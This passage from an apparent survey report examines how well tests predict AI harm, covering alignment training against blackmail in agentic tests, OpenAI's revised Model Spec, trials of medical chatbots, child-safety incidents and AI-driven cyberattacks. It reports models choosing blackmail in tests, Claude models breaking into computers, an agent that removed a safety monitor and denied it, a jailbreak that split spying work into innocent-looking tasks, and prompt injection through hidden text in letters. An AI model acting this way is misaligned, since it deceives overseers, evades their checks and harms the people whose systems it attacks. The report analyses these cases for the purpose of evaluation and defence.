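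Kutasov and colleagues added training material instead of removing such stories. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably, none of it written with the blackmail test in mind. In one comparison, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good answers.

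These experiments are good evidence that some training carries over from giving advice in a chat to acting alone with tools. But they cover only three main scenarios and a finite audit, mostly on Anthropic's smaller models. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, which suggests that they had not fully internalized the training. The researchers say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

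Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less encouraging about the overall record. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw the obvious method fail to generalise and found better ones by trying many datasets against a failure they already knew about. Lindsey's judgement is the better guide to what a developer should expect from a new round of training before testing it.

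Events in the summer of 2026 support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic attributed the break-ins by Claude models partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By May it had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the models involved had probably received such training. The missing cyber safeguards only partly excuse the models' behaviour, because a model with generally good judgement should not need a filter to stop it from breaking into other people's computers.

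Training can fix a failure that people know how to measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. It succeeded with all ten without making the models less capable. Given the blackmail experiments, though, a better score on the target benchmark is weak evidence about how a model will behave elsewhere.

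Checking behaviour elsewhere is also becoming harder. Auditors often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

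### Judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 to address unforeseen situations. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a case. The new version drops much of the old guidance on style and has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

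OpenAI had earlier been wary of giving its models moral discretion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. OpenAI wanted models to follow a chain of command from OpenAI through developers to users, because otherwise it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that an updated chain of command remains in the section on faithfulness to human intent.

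Suppose the benefits office's chatbot still has the old income limit in its instructions, and a claimant's letter mentions the new limit. If the model follows its instructions literally, it will refuse the claim. If it applies the new limit without telling anyone, it makes a decision that belongs to the office, and the claimant may be wrong about the rule. Under the Spec, the model should avoid both errors by pointing out the discrepancy and letting a person decide. Better judgement might therefore help where greater accuracy would not, if a caseworker reads the warning and can get the instructions changed.

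The Spec also tells models to draw on context such as earlier conversations and stored memories. This partly answers the objection that a model cannot determine what its output is for. Such context helps most with honest users, whose past requests show what they want. But a phisher can hide their purpose by opening a new account and mentioning only an urgent deadline.

Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It is still a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution puts more weight on character. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The blackmail experiments suggest that this could matter, since the training that generalised best consisted of carefully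 reasoned answers to ambiguous problems.

One of the new rules tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that followed this rule would be less likely to do damage if its test environment turned out to be connected to the internet. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. A week before publishing the Spec, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

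## Whether tests of a model predict harm in use

In the invented clinic example, the model's test score was the same whether or not a nurse read the letters. Real users, though, might behave predictably enough that a good score reliably indicates little harm.

How much a test needs to predict depends on the decision it informs. A company choosing between two chatbots only needs to know which will do less harm, but a health ministry deciding whether to allow either needs to know how much harm to expect, and therefore how people will use them. Most of the evidence concerns the ministry's question, and it comes largely from outside the laboratory tests that Weidinger and colleagues put in their first layer.

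### Medical advice from chatbots

In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, 32 per cent of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. A bad answer at that point can lead someone who needs an ambulance to stay at home.

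Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the best-known trial of such use, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what the condition might be and what the patient should do. Some participants used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

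| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9 per cent | 56.3 per cent |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5 per cent | Under 44.2 per cent |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. A hospital that had seen only the 94.9 per cent figure would have expected much better results.

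This is partly because a model tested alone receives the whole scenario, while a model in use receives only what the person types. Someone with a sudden headache and a stiff neck may mention only the headache. People also misread the answers, for example by choosing the wrong condition from a list that included the right one. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict the failures either.

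The trial has two obvious limits. The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain may describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The models are also old. A newer chatbot that asked good follow-up questions might get users to mention the symptoms they left out.

Several trials could settle this, but published results are hard to find. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants, compared a language model with ordinary internet searches and finished in July 2025. Tundra Space's directory of clinical trials lists two others. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, a 525-person study planned for the summer of 2026, would test whether three minutes of training helps people who use ChatGPT or Gemini. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage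 by the General Public* compares a standard chatbot with a more structured one designed to handle incomplete descriptions and misread advice.

An earlier German experiment shows that the kind of tool matters. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 600 people read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Each person then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a specialised symptom-checking app, and chose again. With Ada, the share of correct choices rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. Ada's own advice was correct in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70 per cent, so people improved by about two-thirds as much as they would have by always following it. With ChatGPT, the share barely changed, from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent.

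People were about as accurate after reading ChatGPT's advice as before, but their choices became more cautious, which matters for safety. Thirty-nine people chose more urgent care than before and only 11 chose less urgent care. They recognised more of the emergencies (91 per cent, up from 68), although there were too few emergency cases to rule out chance. They also sent more people who could have looked after themselves to the doctor. Two tools with equal accuracy can do very different amounts of harm, because missing an emergency can kill someone and is far worse than a needless appointment.

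The experiment gives less reliable evidence of how often people followed good and bad advice. According to the paper, 170 people in the Ada group started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, but only about 141 of the group's 301 members can have started with a wrong answer. The participants also saw a finished page of advice instead of chatting with either system, so the trial leaves out the incomplete descriptions that caused problems at Oxford.

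Newer models are not necessarily better at this task, even when tested alone. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) put 45 cases to each of 22 ChatGPT models ten times. The best model was right 74 per cent of the time, and newer models showed no overall improvement. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have handled at home. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such figures partly reflect the format of the test. If so, a score may not predict even the same model's performance on questions in another format.

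### Following advice and ignoring it

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore advice that is right. A test of the model alone does not measure either mistake.

Doctors made the second mistake in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74 per cent for doctors who could not, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors got almost no benefit from GPT-4, even though it scored 92 per cent on its own.

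Later trials are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which doctors using GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors using AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone in either trial.

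The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely individual results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Adding AI to a stronger person raised performance by 0.46 over the person alone, while adding a person to a stronger AI lowered it by 0.54. People seem to be better at spotting a weaker AI's mistakes than at deferring to a stronger AI.

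Model tests still have some use despite these results. A model that does well alone will usually help the people who use it, and knowing that may be enough for a company choosing between two products. But how much the model helps depends on who is using it.

Over-reliance is more dangerous when a model's errors follow a pattern. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians used written cases and X-rays to diagnose patients who had breathing failure. Without a model, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations of those predictions did not help much.

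People also influence the models they use. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined eight models and found that a clinician's reasoning can change a model's advice for better or worse. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects a pulled muscle and says so, and the model agrees. The model's answer looks like a second opinion but partly repeats the doctor's own. A test that gives the model only the patient's symptoms cannot detect this effect.

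### The same advice for different users

Accurate advice can still endanger the person who receives it. A strict diet plan might suit a healthy office worker but harm somebody recovering from an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much risk safety tests miss when they ignore the user's circumstances.

The researchers used Reddit posts to write questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another OpenAI model, o3, then rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of the particular user. The scale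 ran from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), and ratings were based mainly on how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Without a profile, the judge scored the answers about 5, or "safe". Once it had read the profile, it gave the same answers 5 or 6 for users of low vulnerability and 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. This happened with all three models and both subjects. At medium vulnerability, the score fell by about one point for health questions and hardly changed for financial ones.

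In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts in two ways, by asking ordinary users what they would be likely to mention and by asking professionals what an adviser most needed to know. Neither kind of fact was enough, so even a user who volunteers five well-chosen facts may get advice that looks safer to an uninformed tester than it is.

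The exact scores deserve little weight, because nobody had systematically checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts. A judge who reads that a user is poor, ill and isolated might also give a low score to almost any advice, even a good doctor's. The study would have been stronger if it had included answers written by professionals for the same users, to see whether those could score 5 or above. The ratings are also only predictions of harm, because the users were invented and nobody acted on the advice.

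The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. An average score can hide a small group at high risk. If 90 per cent of users would rate an answer's safety at 5 and the other 10 per cent at 3, the average is 4.8, and a tester who looks only at the average will see almost nothing wrong.

### Incidents involving children

Incident reports come from real use, so they avoid the main weakness of trials and ratings. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported cases in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. The systems included chatbots, image generators, video recommendations and driverless cars. For each case, the researchers chose the one failure most directly linked to the harm.

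| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, such as a product unsuitable for children or a breach of regulations | 779 | 59 per cent |
| Misuse, mostly malicious | 297 | 22 per cent |
| The model's own behaviour, such as unreliability or invented facts | 196 | 15 per cent |
| Privacy and the handling of data | 59 | 4 per cent |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models are necessary but cannot anticipate the kinds of harm that people most often report. Two of their cases show why. Pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of girls in their class into fake nudes. The girls did not use the app themselves, so protections for its users could not have helped them. In the United States, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot persona. A test that scores one answer at a time can miss harm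 that builds up over months.

In the third case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The researchers classed this as a model failure, but they also call the error ordinary and attribute its severity to the surrounding procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before the police responded. A different rule for choosing the main failure would have put the case in the first row of the table.

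Other failures blamed on deployment could instead be blamed on the model. When Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the researchers blamed the deployment. A developer might reply that a well-trained model, told the user's age, would have changed the subject. The 59 per cent figure therefore depends partly on definitions, and the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. When two of them classified the same sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failures scored 0.67 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions.

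The study also does not record which safety tests the models had passed, or with what scores, although its title would lead readers to expect this as its main evidence. It shows that harm often arises in ways that ordinary tests do not examine, but without the scores it cannot show whether models that score better cause fewer incidents.

No collection of incidents can give the rate of harm without two further numbers, the amount of use and the share of harm that anyone reports:

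reported incidents = uses × rate of harm × share of harm reported

Suppose an image app harms 100 children in a year and the press reports half of the cases, while a companion chatbot makes 1,000 children unhealthily dependent on it and the press reports 1% of the cases. A database of reported cases would list 50 incidents for the app and 10 for the chatbot, although the chatbot harmed ten times as many children. Jiao and colleagues expect a bias in this direction, because fake nudes lead to police inquiries and headlines while dependence grows in private. Reported incidents rose steeply after 2022, but so did the use of AI, so the figures don't show whether that use became more dangerous.

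Incidents are better evidence of how harm happens. A single well-documented case shows that harm can happen in a particular way, and it may reveal a step that nobody thought to test, such as armed police responding to an alarm before anyone has looked at the image that triggered it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. American forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets, and people still dispute how much the software contributed to the strike.

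EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking. Some staff trusted these recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports that also blame ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September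 2026).

Palantir's denial and Bloomberg's account could both be true. If the records listed the school as a military base, software that repeated this would have worked as designed, much as the Mars lander's did. A test with correct records would have shown no fault. But the software may still have contributed by making the process so fast that people checked less. Whether it did depends on whether the slower process would have caught the error, which only a detailed official account could show.

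The UN mission, working from outside, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, adds that the mission rejected the explanation that missiles aimed at a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, since staff who believed an outdated record would have aimed at the school building itself, but it does not establish what part the software played.

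The Pentagon's findings would be more useful on that point. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were calling on the Pentagon to release them, but according to Newsweek it had still not done so by 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, over-reliance is still possible, because it means that a human makes the decision but trusts the advice too much.

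Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. A developer in that position can test its model's general behaviour but not how officers will treat the output when they have only minutes to approve a list.

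### Better tests and monitoring in use

Better tests could catch some of these failures before release. Developers could run trials like the Oxford one on each important new product, with real people and incomplete descriptions. An army could put outdated records into an exercise and count how many wrong targets its staff approve. Security testers have made their tests more realistic by letting models operate across whole simulated networks.

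Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use simulated users. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests health chatbots for Kenya, India and South Africa this way. For the Kenyan chatbot, which coaches people on diabetes and diet, it combines up to 55 scenarios with ten kinds of user. Some simulated users mention an emergency symptom while asking a routine question about food, and others cannot afford what the chatbot recommends. These tests can find problems before anyone is at risk. Given the Oxford result, however, a good score with simulated users is weak evidence of how real users will fare until someone has compared the two for that product.

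Rare failures are beyond the reach of any test of practical size. Suppose testers put 1,000 realistic cases to a chatbot and get no dangerous answers. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a clean run like this would still happen about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers who see 1,000 safe answers and no dangerous ones cannot confidently exclude a failure rate just below 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, because a single dangerous answer in a realistic test proves that the failure exists, while 1,000 safe answers only limit how common it can be, and only for cases like those in the test.

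Other harms develop only after testing. The clinic's nurse may grow careless about checking letters, or teenagers may start confiding in a homework assistant. Only monitoring in use can detect such changes. The clinic could occasionally include a letter with a known error and record whether the nurse catches it, which would show growing reliance before a patient was harmed.

Unlike tests, monitoring does not come with correct answers against which to check a model's output. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists this among the limits of checking systems while they run. A provider can see that its chatbot told someone to stay at home, but not whether that person was in hospital the next day. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that the evidence on whether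 people follow a chatbot's health advice rests largely on what they say they would do. To learn what they did, a provider would have to contact a sample of users afterwards or, with their consent, link conversations to medical records.

Jiao and colleagues want governments to require reports of incidents involving children, with standard details such as the child's age group and the setting. This would reduce the dependence on journalists and lawsuits. To calculate rates, regulators would also need to know how many children use each product and for how long. The proposed details leave out these figures, which the companies that run the products are best placed to supply.

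## Cyberattacks: the model's ability and the network's defences

Computer security allows a closer comparison between tests and real use than medicine does, because testers can give a model a whole simulated network to break into, and in 2026 criminals and spies began using AI agents widely against real networks. The outcome of the hardest test depended on which model was attacking, whereas the outcome of most attacks that governments have described depended on whether the victim had dealt with weak passwords and old flaws.

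### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

People use "AI cyberattack" to mean three things. An attacker can use AI against someone else's computers, break into an AI system through the ordinary software around it, or write text that tricks an AI agent into acting against its owner.

Attackers who use AI often rely on what security agencies call an agentic offensive framework, software that equips an AI agent with hacking tools. As The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explains, the operator sets a goal, and the framework divides it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. It can work on many targets at once. Security specialists use the same frameworks for penetration tests of their clients' networks, so defenders cannot tell from the software alone whether an attack is hostile.

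An intruder might not need AI to break into an AI system, since a flaw in any program on the clinic's server could give them control of the chatbot. If the clinic uses an agent, the intruder could gain more, because the agent holds digital keys to other systems, such as the appointments calendar. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers are taking over machine accounts and keys like these, whose activity blends in with normal business. The bureau recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones that each permit only a specific task.

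Hostile text works because documents reach the model in the same input as the owner's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. A claimant's letter to the benefits office might contain a hidden instruction for the chatbot to approve the claim. The FBI lists emails, invoices and customer requests as examples of documents that can carry such text. It wants organisations to build systems in which a tool that reads outside documents cannot make payments, change records or alter settings without a person's approval.

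Developers also train models to ignore hostile text, but a limit on what the tool can do still works when that training fails. The weak point is the person who approves the chatbot's proposals, because a caseworker with six minutes for each claim may accept whatever it proposes.

### Three models and a hardened network

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it had seen finish The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company with weak defences. The institute estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take people about 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The designers had left a route through the network for models to find.

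They left no such route in Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which represents the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network separates office work, administration and research, and runs software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. The testers gave each model the single goal of taking administrative control of the research computers, with no advice on how to do it.

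The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and its older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

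The Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

Twelve successes in a row are enough to exclude a low success rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, a perfect record would still occur about once in 20 sets of 12 runs:

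0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

So the true rate is probably higher than that, provided the conditions stay the same. At a real company, they would not.

The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. By OpenAI's own count, Astra in public use refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of tests designed to get round its safeguards. The experiment shows what an attacker could do with the model if those safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights.

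The network had automatic protection, but no team investigated alarms or locked the intruder out. The median run lasted 15 hours, long enough for an attentive security team to intervene if it noticed something wrong. The test cannot show whether a team would notice, or whether the model could hide, keep its access or do lasting damage while people were trying to remove it.

A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models start further inside the network than the designers intended, so they could reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute regards this as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can move through a network than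 of how well they can get in from the internet. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

Other differences make a real company harder or easier to attack. The institute had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers had no patches issued since September. Zero Energy is also small, with no cloud services, employees or forgotten old machines. A real network gives an intruder more to search through, but also more passwords to steal and more mistakes to exploit. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

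These limits matter less for the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on the same network without active defenders, although the institute says more time or different prompting might have helped it. GPT-6 Astra also did better in separate tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluated the model with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

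### Attacks on real organisations

In the best-known early case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The attackers had divided the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

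Anthropic could close those accounts because it ran Claude on its own service, but the wave of attacks in late 2026 relied heavily on software that nobody can withdraw. ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, came out in July, and attackers adopted it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. A search of web data up to 24 November found 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels, about 90 per cent of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

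The largest documented campaigns targeted many organisations but seriously compromised only some of them. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and installed malware at nine. Microsoft described another group, aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, that group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

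A low success rate may not deter attackers when attempts are cheap. If an automated attempt costs $100 and one in 20 works, each break-in costs $2,000 on average, so the attacker can profit from victims who were once too small to be worth a skilled person's time.

Switzerland has given the clearest national figures. On 24 November 2026, its National Cyber Security Centre announced its first confirmed cases in an advisory, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. The advisory said the attackers had succeeded in every case the centre knew of. Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that there had been five attacks and four break-ins. Three of the attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) notes that SRF did not explain the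 change in the count. Schütz reported no major outages.

Four successes in five attempts do not establish an 80 per cent success rate. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that some of the victims were small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report an intruder who got in than one who tried a few passwords and moved on. CrowdStrike's figure of nine in more than 200 is probably a better guide to how often such attacks work because it follows one group across its targets, although that group may not be typical.

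American agencies describe more widespread attacks but give fewer figures. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says it has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. The FBI then warned on 5 December of campaigns that had been under way since at least October, but named no victims or culprits. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence" because of an order from President Trump, so the term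 in the warning's title does not imply a more powerful system.

### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

The national agencies largely agree about how these attacks succeed. CISA says that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, found the same message in alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The Swiss agency lists default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws among the openings agents use. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours.

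The British NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency believes good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The agency adds that the attack frameworks are easy to detect for now because they try so many things so quickly. Later frameworks might be built for stealth.

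Even accidental break-ins have mostly exploited simple weaknesses. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Unlike these cases, the Zero Energy test isolated the effect of the model, because the institute changed the model and kept the network the same. The autumn's attackers used similar tools against thousands of networks, and who suffered depended largely on the networks' defences. The British agency says attackers can make do with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, which limits how much safeguards on the leading models can achieve. Repairing a known flaw stops every model from exploiting it, but a model that can do original research may find an unknown one.

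### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same abilities to find the flaws first, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021. The largest public trial was the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the finalists' systems had to find and patch them without human help. Together, they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The average task cost about $152.

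The contest showed that automated repair was possible at a modest cost. But the setting was favourable because the organisers could check each patch against a flaw they had created themselves. Maintainers of real software must check that a patch does not break something else, and they may be volunteers.

Model developers have since given some defenders early access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, and continues to monitor those users.

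Early access helps a hospital only indirectly. A software company with access can find a flaw and publish a patch, but the hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates. Suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 100 patches a month, and the number arriving rises from 100 to 150. After six months, 300 patches are waiting, and attackers can read about the flaws those patches would fix.

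Handing the installation to an AI agent would be faster but brings its own risk. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a post by Dave Chismon of the British NCSC, who argues that attack suits automation better than defence. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and can try again if it fails. A defending agent often cannot tell whether it has prevented anything, and it works on systems that people are using. A bad patch could cut off every employee who connects from home.

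Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging other uses partly by how far their effects could spread and how easily someone could undo them. The FBI goes further and wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected computers automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. The two positions are compatible for actions such as locking an office worker's account for ten minutes, which does little harm if the alarm was false. But isolating the computer that displays patients' heart rhythms could be dangerous, and most alarms are false when attacks are rare. A hospital would therefore need to decide in advance which machines a program may disconnect.

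### The exposure window

Publishing a patch also tells attackers where to look. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out which flaw the patch repairs and write an exploit, a working way to abuse it. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then exposed. Counting from the day of publication,

days of exposure = days until the patch is installed − days until an exploit appears

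with a minimum of zero. Take an invented utility that needs 30 days to install a patch. If exploits appear after 20 days, it is exposed for 10. If AI shortens the attackers' work to 2 days, the utility is exposed for 28, although its own staff are no slower than before.

| Time to install the patch | Exploit after 20 days | Exploit after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 days exposed | 0 days exposed |
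| 10 days | 0 | 8 |
| 30 days | 10 | 28 |
| 90 days | 70 | 88 |

An organisation that patches within 24 hours, as the Swiss agency advises for critical updates on internet-connected systems, stays safe in both cases. An organisation that takes 90 days is exposed for almost the entire period.

The last two rows both gain 18 days, so the longer window does not by itself explain why the slowest organisations have most to fear. The number of attacks matters too, because the average number of attempts per flaw is the length of the window multiplied by the rate of attack. Suppose that automation raises the rate of serious attempts on an exposed network from one every 100 days to one every 10. Together with the longer window, this raises the average per flaw from 0 to 0.8 for the organisation that patches in 10 days and from 0.1 to 2.8 for the one that patches in 30. The increase is largest for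 the one that patches in 90 days, from 0.7 to 8.8.

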